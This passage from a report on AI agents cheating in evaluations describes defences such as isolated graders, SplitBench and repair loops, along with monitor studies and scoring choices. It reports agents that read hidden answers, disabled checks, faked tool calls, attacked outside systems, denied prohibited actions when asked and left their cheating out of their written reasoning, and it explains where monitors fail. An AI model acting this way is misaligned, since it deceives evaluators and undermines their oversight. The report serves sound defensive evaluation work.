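| Grading in a separate environment | 82–95% for leaks, tampering, smuggled files and forged results |
| Hiding the grading files until the agent stops | most of the leaks that a separate environment fixes |
| An ordinary user account for the agent | about half for leaks and tampering |
| Read-only task files | about a third for tampering |
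| Limits on system calls and privileges | 2% |
| Blocking the network | 2% |
| A fresh environment for each run | none |

These figures are probably too high for a new model, because nobody reran the agents to see whether they would find another way to cheat. The ranking also reflects the benchmarks, where most of the cheating happened on the agent's own machine. In OpenAI's July incident, the network mattered far more.

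None of the measures fixed graders that count an error as a pass, or tests that accept bad work. Isolation can also fail when the agent's submission changes how the grader works. In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agent's files switched off the final check, so an isolated grader that rebuilt the project exactly as submitted passed an invalid proof.

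### Keeping the answers out of reach

The easiest defence is to delete answers the agent doesn't need to see. In Thaman's version, the agent could read only the current task's inputs and write only to an output folder and a scratch folder. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes similar preparation for training tasks. Its developers clean the version history, remove files that could reveal existing solutions, or build a fresh environment with only the required materials. They also write blocking rules based on cheating they have already observed.

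Cutting off an agent's access to the project's history and the web makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a programmer fixing a bug can normally use both. The benchmark might underestimate how useful the agent would be at work, though it gives a better idea of whether the agent can find a fix by itself.

Deleting files can't remove an answer that is already public. When Houlamy and colleagues attacked their own hardened tasks, 12 passes relied only on published answers that the attacking model had memorized in training or found online. Evaluators can keep new test inputs private, but then outsiders can't check those tests for mistakes.

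### Patching a shared environment

After BenchJack had broken ten benchmarks, Wang and colleagues used it to repair them. In each round, BenchJack builds an exploit, a coding agent patches the benchmark, and BenchJack attacks the patched version. The loop stops when BenchJack can't produce a working exploit or when the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

One round of patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack looked for new ones, only four benchmarks had improved by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable because of flaws that Wang and colleagues call "design choices to be undone". In both, the agent's work shares an environment with the tests, so it can interfere with the grading in many ways, and a patch blocks only some of them.

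The four benchmarks that improved were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks in each, and none in WebArena or OSWorld. Wang and colleagues credit strong isolation, predictable scoring and structured output. But isolation failure was also one of the two main flaws they found in SWE-bench Pro, so an evaluator can't always tell from the type of flaw whether patches will work.

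### Separating the tests from the verdict

Moving the tests to a clean machine doesn't fully solve the problem of a shared environment, because the tests usually have to run the agent's code. That code can then take over the new machine and report a pass. SplitBench, which Houlamy and colleagues published in November 2026, therefore also separates running the tests from judging the results. SplitBench grades the scripting-language task mentioned earlier, in which the code should turn "abcdef" into "ace", as follows:

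1. The agent works on its own machine, which has the public task materials but not the expected answers.
2. When the agent stops, SplitBench shuts the machine down and copies only the files that the agent changed in the folders meant for its work. Any system tools it replaced and any programs it left running stay behind.
3. SplitBench adds those files to a fresh copy of the original machine. Each test, or group of tests that the benchmark normally runs together, gets its own copy with no network access.
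4. A trusted program called the Oracle, which runs elsewhere and alone holds the answers, sends the test's input. Here that is the expression to evaluate, without the expected "ace".
5. A small program on the test machine runs the agent's code on this input and returns whatever comes out.
6. The Oracle compares the returned value with "ace" and decides whether the agent passes. SplitBench then destroys the test machine.

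The agent's code can still forge everything that leaves the test machine, but a false report that all tests passed has no effect. To pass, the code must return the right value for an input it has just received. A crash, a timeout or a badly formed reply counts as a failure.

Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE to this design. For each task, one agent rewrote the grading and another reviewed the result, looking for ways to break it. They converted 180 of the 202 tasks at a median cost of about $10 per task. The reviewing agent asked for changes to 173 of the conversions and found a security problem in 67, so evaluators would be unwise to skip the review.

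Fourteen of the 22 remaining tasks needed something the design doesn't support, such as a running service as the finished product, special privileges or a speed target. All 14 came from Terminal-Bench, where they make up about a sixth of the tasks, so its converted version covers less system administration and performance work.

To check whether conversion had changed the verdicts, the researchers had two models attempt every task and graded the same files with both the original grader and SplitBench. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In twelve, the agent had changed or added test files, which SplitBench ignores. The comparison leaves out seven attempts that SplitBench wrongly rejected because of an error in two of the conversions.

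The researchers then told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each task without solving it, and let it read all the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 126 of the model's 168 completed attempts (75%). The rejection rate was 84% when the model had only a general description of SplitBench. The instructions ruled out container escapes and attacks on the network controls, because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it. The test is therefore good evidence about grader gaming but not about boundary breaches.

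Of the 42 informed attacks that passed, 33 exploited weak tests. SplitBench keeps each benchmark's original tests, including their gaps. One Terminal-Bench task requires a program that draws random samples from any suitable distribution the user specifies. The tests check the statistics of samples from only one distribution, the standard normal, so the attacking model's program passed by always returning standard normal samples, even though the Oracle's comparison was correct.

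Most of the remaining passes rely on weak tests, because the design had closed the easier routes. The original graders had the same weakness and accepted 40 of the 47 submissions that exploited it across both sets of attacks. Someone has to write tests that cover more of the task's requirements, because better isolation won't fix this.

Three other informed attacks passed by producing acceptable values without the requested code. For example, an agent that was asked to add statistical functions to a library instead used another library that already had them. The Oracle can't detect this because it receives only the returned values. The design has another gap because 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions still rely on the test software's own report for tests that check whether existing features still work.

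### Repairing the tests

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, describes a way to automate more of this repair. Their system first moves grading to a separate machine. Then a model with access to the grader's code looks for exploits, and another model repairs the grader or changes which files reach it.

The system accepts a repair only if it passes three checks. A review must find that the repair has not weakened any important test, known honest solutions must still pass, and a fresh agent must still be able to solve the task. The system then attacks the repaired version for up to 15 rounds.

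The researchers used GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, to harden 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The table gives success rates per attempt for the stronger Claude Opus 5.

| Claude Opus 5's attempt | Original | Separate grader | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without information about the grader | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack guided by published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
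| Honest solution | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The separate grader stopped most attacks based on published exploits but barely hindered an attacker that could read the code. Repairs helped much more against that attacker. The first two rounds of repairs cut its success rate by 19 percentage points, but the last five cut it by only 4.

Repairs that left the agent and grader in the same environment did little to stop an informed attacker, which still succeeded in 92.8% of attempts. This is consistent with BenchJack, which failed to patch benchmarks with this shared setup.

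A repair can also block honest work. When Zeng and colleagues dropped the three checks, the success rate of informed attacks fell further, to 57.5%, but that of honest attempts fell to 71.2%. In one task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 known solutions, and only a fresh attempt revealed that it had left out a file another valid solution needed. Evaluators who measure hardening only by how many attacks fail could easily make their tasks unsolvable.

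Informed attackers passed SplitBench in 25% of attempts, compared with 63% here, but this gap may not mean that SplitBench is much stronger. The two studies used different tasks and attacking models. Zeng and colleagues also showed the attacker the test files, which in many benchmarks contain the expected answers, while Houlamy and colleagues kept the answers hidden. The methods fix different faults, so an evaluator could use SplitBench to protect the verdict and a repair loop to find weak tests.

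### Fresh machines, narrower networks and independent layers

Using a fresh machine for each run fixed none of the cases Zheng and colleagues studied, because those agents cheated within a single run. It still helps when an evaluation involves thousands of runs, since leftover files could let one agent pass a discovery to the next. SplitBench goes further and uses a fresh machine for each group of tests, which stops one test from changing the result of another. This takes more computing, and software the agent installed outside its work folders is lost before grading.

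Narrower network access limits an agent's abilities more. SplitBench allows access only to the sites a task needs, and by default it turns off web search and other tools hosted by the model's provider, because their traffic would bypass its controls. GPT 6.1 Sol passed 142 tasks in each of two runs with the original set-up, and 140 and 134 in two runs with SplitBench. The drop may be chance, but the restrictions could also make an agent fail some tasks it would otherwise have passed honestly.

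A system that inspected individual requests could block some misuse of allowed sites, but it would have to read the agent's encrypted traffic.

Since the July incident, OpenAI has been building several layers of protection that don't depend on one another:

- High-risk code must run inside virtual machines.
- One set of network controls protects the sandbox, and a separate set protects the computer cluster around it.
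- Firewalls enforce the limits, and further controls are meant to stop an agent or a compromised service from changing them.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach.

High-risk runs are not allowed to access the internet directly or through another system, though some can use a service that stores copies of web pages. OpenAI is using its own models to test these defences regularly, because a small change elsewhere in the network can open a gap.

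If an attack gets past each of three layers 5% of the time, and the layers fail independently, it gets past all three about once in 8,000 attempts. But if 1% of attacks can bypass every layer by taking over a shared service, the overall success rate is at least 1%, which is 80 times higher. Adding a fourth layer wouldn't help much unless it also covered the shared service. In July, the package mirror was such a service.

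### Repairing or removing impossible tasks

Hardening can make a task impossible, so evaluators have to check after each change that the reference solution still works. Repairs take many hours of expert work, and some tasks, including some in ExploitGym, have no reference solution. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration mistakes make it hard to ensure that every training task is solvable.

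Removing every unsolved task would take less work, but it would also remove the hardest solvable ones. If OpenAI dropped the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved, it could fail to notice when a new model becomes able to solve some of them. As a compromise, evaluators could keep these tasks in a separate set, run them with smaller budgets and the strongest containment, and let agents report that a task seems impossible. Agents might still fail tasks they could solve with a larger budget, so evaluators would have to decide whether the extra information from a longer run is worth the risk.

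### Securing the environment or training the model

Wang and colleagues argue that benchmarks must be "secure by design", and Houlamy and colleagues treat every tested agent as an attacker. On this view, an environment should produce a correct score even if the model tries to cheat. The alternative is to train models not to cheat. As part of its response, OpenAI is adding more examples of safe behaviour to early training and using reward models in later training to discourage cheating and unauthorised access.

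The best reason to train models to behave well is that some tests need access that an agent could misuse. An agent with real internet access can attack outsiders without breaking any barrier, as happened in AISI's evaluation. Users also need agents that behave well on real tasks, where there may be no isolated machine or independent grader.

The set-up can also greatly change behaviour. In OpenAI's preliminary ExploitGym experiments, a production harness and system prompt could cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the baseline, which used the lighter, more generic kind of prompt that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. The report attributes the production harness and prompt to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in another.

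Such a large effect makes a clear prompt worth using in any evaluation that could cause harm. But about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and 1% of them would still be seven agents. Seven might have discovered and shared much less, or just one might have been enough to carry out the attack.

Training can also make cheating more common if the training environment is weak. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. A secure training environment is therefore part of training a model not to cheat. Similarly, *IQuest-Q1* excludes confirmed cheating from its training data.

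To get an accurate score, though, hardening the environment has to come before training the agent. In the earlier formula, undeserved passes depend on $r$, the share of tasks with an open unintended route, and $u$, the chance that the agent takes that route when it can't solve the task. Hardening lowers $r$, and training lowers $u$.

In the earlier example, every task had an open route. Undeserved passes added 3.5 percentage points to the score of an agent that took the route on 5% of the tasks it couldn't solve, and 35 points if it did so on half of those tasks. If only 5% of the tasks had an open route, undeserved passes would add at most 3.5 points, even for an agent that cheated whenever it could.

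An evaluator can estimate $r$ before testing a model and reuse the estimate, unless new attacks have made it too low. But $u$ can change with the model, prompt, budget and difficulty of the task. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks but sometimes did on harder ones. Evaluators often test a model because they don't yet know how it behaves, so they can't base their trust in its score on an assumption that it behaves well. Assuming good behaviour would also favour the models that cheat most when evaluators compare models from different developers.

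## Reading the runs and reporting the score

Hardening the environment rarely removes every way to cheat, so evaluators also have to find out how each agent got its score. They can read the transcripts, have a model read them, or check what the agent did against records it couldn't change. They then have to decide what to do with runs where an agent cheated.

### What each kind of check misses

People handle unusual cases best, but they can read only a small share of the runs because a single agent can take thousands of actions and write millions of tokens. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no cheating has inflated those results, though its reviewers could have failed to recognise some cheating.

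Most large reviews therefore start with a model, as CAISI's search of its old logs did. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for models that look for reward hacking, found that two inexpensive judges were right more than 93% of the time. But on two collections of long tool-use runs, the kind agent evaluations produce, the four strongest judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the benchmark's other open-ended material. Evaluators can save money by having one model pick out excerpts for another to judge, but accuracy fell when a weaker model chose the excerpts.

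*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends developing the judge's instructions in stages. The evaluator starts with a broad question such as "did the agent cheat?", reads some transcripts, and turns the question into explicit conditions. People then label a separate set of runs to test the judge. The judge also needs the full task instructions to tell forbidden actions from permitted ones.

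The accuracy a judge needs depends on its purpose. An evaluator looking for rare, dangerous actions should worry most about misses, since people can quickly dismiss a few false alarms. An evaluator using the judge to correct a score has to keep both misses and false alarms low.

People and models reviewing a run are both limited by its transcript, which may not show which files reached the grader or whether an agent's edit had any effect. An agent that escapes its sandbox may also be able to alter the transcript. Some ExploitGym agents faked tool calls, appearing to run one command while running another.

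Zheng and colleagues' system, BenchShield, avoids this by recording events in the infrastructure around the agent, such as what passed to the grader and where the score came from. They tested it on 144 runs, some honest and some replays of known cheating. It reached a verdict on 126 and was right in 96% of those. It wrongly flagged three honest runs as cheating, and in two cheating runs it reported that a route to cheating was open but not that the agent had used it. A model given only the task, the transcript and the score was right 36% of the time.

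The gap is probably smaller on ordinary runs, because Zheng and colleagues chose tasks where a verdict required evidence from the infrastructure. If the 18 runs without a verdict count as errors, BenchShield's accuracy falls to 84%. The full check costs $5 to $10 per run, mostly for the models that interpret what the agent did.

That interpretation is necessary because records alone can't establish what events meant. When an agent downloaded the hidden answers to the telecom task, it crossed no technical boundary and submitted its work in the normal way, so someone had to recognise that the files were the answers.

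Evaluators should also have people read a random sample of the passes that the monitor didn't flag. If they read 60 and find no cheating, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the unflagged passes contain cheating that a person would recognise. Reading only the flagged runs can reveal false alarms but can't show how much cheating the monitor missed.

### AISI's study of five models

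AISI's July 2026 study used a model-based monitor to search for unprompted cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. The monitor labelled whole runs and individual actions. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by checking it against cheating that people had already found. People can only find cheating they recognise, so this test may have made the monitor look more thorough than it was. AISI treats its results as lower bounds.

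It published the rates in a chart. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives these figures from it:

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The order of the three OpenAI models may be chance. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 18%, even if the runs were independent. The table counts attempts to cheat, including failed ones, so it doesn't show how much cheating would have raised the scores.

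The agents commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target (including the one they were running on), or probed the evaluation software for the answer. Some tried several methods in one run. GPT-5.6 Sol searched for solutions online at the highest rate, according to The Decoder.

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't consistently admit to the attempts, and described them as wrong in less than half of cases. Often they acknowledged the action but called it allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. Asking can therefore help a reviewer find cheating, but a model's denial is weak evidence that it didn't cheat.

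The models' written reasoning didn't reliably reveal cheating either. In 87% of its cheating cases, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action, because it decides as it goes how much reasoning to write. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported from AISI's testing that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

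Reading a transcript after a run can correct the score, but by then it is too late to stop an attack. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October the institute had added the live monitoring it promised after agents attacked outsiders during its July tests.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found in its logs

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) give a larger example from outside cybersecurity. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They inspected 2,184 of the transcripts, from four benchmarks, with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search transcripts for behaviour the user describes.

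On AssistantBench, which sets web research tasks, agents found the reference answer online in eight cases, either in the published dataset or in a paper. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

The most damaging leak came from TAU-bench's official code, which included an agent that showed the model a few worked examples before it started. Some of these examples were real test items. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent, and they discarded all of its results. The models did not cause the leak, and the final scores alone would not have revealed it.

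The inspection also has gaps. People checked samples of 31 to 49 flagged runs on three benchmarks and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, but those flags were about following instructions and verifying work, not about taking shortcuts. Kapoor and colleagues also didn't measure how much the judge missed, because that would have meant reading many long, unflagged transcripts. AssistantBench may therefore well have had more than eight leaked answers.

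Reading transcripts can also show that a score is too low. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three of the benchmarks, agents ran into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline tasks in TAU-bench, starting with those that nearly every agent failed and those on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. A judge model compared each transcript with the reference answer without seeing the grade, and people checked its conclusions. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty.

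Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five tries from 20.8% to 40.0%. The faulty tasks made up half the set, so removing them would have exactly doubled the score if agents had never reliably passed one. The actual rise is close to that, so the faulty tasks had done little more than lower scores by a fixed proportion.

### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

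METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a score can depend on how evaluators treat the cheating they detect. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

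| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. The way cheating is counted can change an ordinary success rate by no more than the share of runs in which the agent cheated, but it can change a time horizon by more, because a time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve crosses 50%. If a model seems to pass most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond the range of the data, so the estimate depends largely on the curve's assumed shape.

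Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks, which would have helped most to locate that point. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR regards none of the three estimates as robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of the best existing models. It also judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. These conclusions are plausible, but part of the evidence came from the developer, and other benchmarks can be vulnerable to cheating too. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

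METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was overt and that OpenAI had reported related incidents, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR could become more worried if future models seem to cheat much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. So evaluators can't treat a falling rate of detected cheating as proof that models are cheating less.

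### Ten runs scored four ways

The same choice is easier to follow with a small invented example. An agent attempts ten tasks once each. It solves four honestly, fails three honestly, and passes the other three by cheating. The evaluator could report any of these scores:

| Treatment of the three cheating runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10 | 70% |
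| Drop | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Rerun on repaired tasks, where the agent passes one of the three | 5 of 10 | 50% |

Kirgis and colleagues object to counting the runs as successes because a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will do elsewhere. An agent that found an answer file during a test will usually not find one at work. The argument for counting them is that users care about results and the agent got them.

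Dropping the runs assumes that the agent would have done as well on the three missing tasks as on the other seven. Agents tend to cheat more when the honest work is hard, so the missing tasks are probably harder than average and the 57% score is probably too high. If an evaluator drops different tasks for different models, the models' scores are also no longer comparable.

Whether to count cheating runs as failures or rerun them depends on when the agent began cheating. Suppose an agent can solve each task half the time, and cheats whenever its honest attempt fails. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives the correct score, 50%. Repairing the tasks and rerunning only those runs gives 75%, because the agent gets a second honest try at every task it failed.

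Now suppose the same agent always takes the shortcut before trying the task. Counting cheats as failures gives a score of zero, and rerunning without the shortcut gives 50%. Thaman's log-search task resembled this second case, since o3 did the work honestly once the shortcut was gone.

The transcript usually shows which case applies. In the cheating episodes that Zheng and colleagues collected, the median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through the run, after the agent had done some legitimate work. Scoring such a run as a failure is then closer to the truth. An evaluator who has the resources should avoid the problem by rerunning every model on all the repaired tasks, including those it had passed honestly. If an impossible task can't be repaired, the evaluator should remove it for every model.

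Failed attempts need a separate rule. If the agent in the first example had also tried and failed to read the tests in one of its four honest passes, a policy of failing every run with an attempt would lower its score to 30%. The lower score makes sense as a penalty for misconduct but understates the agent's ability. Leaving the score unchanged and reporting the attempt separately would be clearer.

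All these calculations assume the evaluator has found every cheat. If a monitor misses one of the three, counting detected cheats as failures gives a score of 50% instead of 40%, so even the strictest treatment can overstate what an agent can do.

### Recording where a leaked answer came from

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort leaked information by the defences it gets past. Four of their five types reach the model in training, through the test item itself, the source someone wrote it from, later news of the outcome, or many similar items. Keeping a test private prevents only the first of these. The fifth type, which they call acquired, is an answer that the agent obtains during the run. They divide it by where the answer was:

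| Where the answer was | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| In the environment | the index file that o3 found in Thaman's benchmark | removing leftover answers |
| On the web | the newer library version that o3 fetched in CAISI's SWE-bench runs | cutting off the network |
| Behind a breached boundary | possibly the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, though its aim is disputed | monitoring the boundary, which detects a breach but doesn't prevent it |

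An evaluator has to record acquired answers for each run because they depend on what the agent could reach and what it did in that run. If the same model takes a benchmark once with internet access and once without, only the first run may contain a looked-up answer. The benchmark's designers can't guarantee that everyone will run it without internet access.

Angulo and colleagues therefore attach their disclosure form to a published score, not to a benchmark. It has four fields:

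- Strata: scores for separate groups of test items, with the size of each group.
- Elicitation budget: the harness and its version, the resources the agent had, the number of attempts, and how the evaluator combined them.
- Contamination controls: for each of the five types, "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
- Regeneration: whether anyone has published a procedure for making new test items.

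"Unknown" is a legitimate answer, because an outside evaluator often can't inspect a model's training data. But evaluators have their own transcripts and network records, so "unknown" for acquired answers usually means that nobody checked. An evaluator may enter "controlled" for acquired answers only if every possible source of answers was under control. Where a breach was possible, the evaluator must also have monitored the boundary, because an agent that got out could have altered its own transcript. One of the sample records in *Benchmark Contamination* breaks this rule. It lists acquired answers as "controlled" because the network was closed and the transcripts were reviewed, but nobody had monitored the boundary, so the entry should be "unknown".

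To see whether outsiders could apply these categories, two people who hadn't helped design them coded published reports and papers. On the 29 documents in the main comparison, their agreement on the eight items ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One coder coded some documents a second time and scored 0.84 against their own earlier answers.

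Some of the lowest figures make agreement look worse than it was. Two items scored 0.00 even though the coders agreed on 79% of documents, because hardly any document mentioned those controls and agreeing that something is absent raises the statistic very little. The disagreement over acquired answers is more serious. The coders agreed on only 55% of documents, and ten of the 18 disagreements were about whether the item applied at all. Angulo and colleagues have since written a stricter rule for this but haven't tested it. Evaluators filling in the form for their own runs should find this item easier, because they know what access the agent had.

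The same exercise showed that evaluators disclose little. Only 13% of the 38 documents fully described the elicitation budget. Of the 21 in which the model could reach anything outside itself, only one stated a specific control against acquired answers, and none addressed all five types.

Outsiders can't verify the form's entries, and the form leaves out grader gaming. An agent that switched off the tests could have a clean record on all five types, so an evaluator should add a line on whether the agent could change or deceive the grader, and whether it did.

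### What to ask for before trusting a score

A reader should first ask for two scores, one counting detected cheats as failures and the other counting them as successes. If both support the same decision, the choice between them matters little. Otherwise, the right score to use depends on the decision. A company buying a coding agent should plan around the lower score, because it needs an agent that can do the work without a leaked answer. Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release should take the higher score seriously, because an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, and breaking the test may itself be a dangerous skill.

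These figures are only as reliable as the search for cheating that produced them. "We found no cheating" means little unless the evaluator also says how many transcripts people read, what share of known cheats the monitor caught, and whether anyone looked at passing runs the monitor hadn't flagged. The reader also needs to know the agent's budget, how many attempts it had, and what it could reach on the network.

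A thorough search of the transcripts for cheating matters less if the environment is hard to break. The evaluator can provide evidence that it is by reporting what a strong model scored when told to pass without solving the tasks, and by confirming that reference solutions passed in the same configuration. If the model told to cheat scored near zero even with the full budget, undetected cheating probably had little effect on the real score. If it passed everything, the reader has to rely on the transcripts to judge whether cheating affected the real score.

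Outsiders should be able to read the logs of an agent's runs. Kapoor and colleagues published all of theirs, and the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench leaderboards have begun to release logs too. Developers may have good reasons to withhold some, such as trade secrets, users' privacy or the risk of leaking test answers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators restricted access. When a model scores far above its closest rivals and nobody outside the company that developed it has read the logs, a reader should treat the result as unconfirmed.
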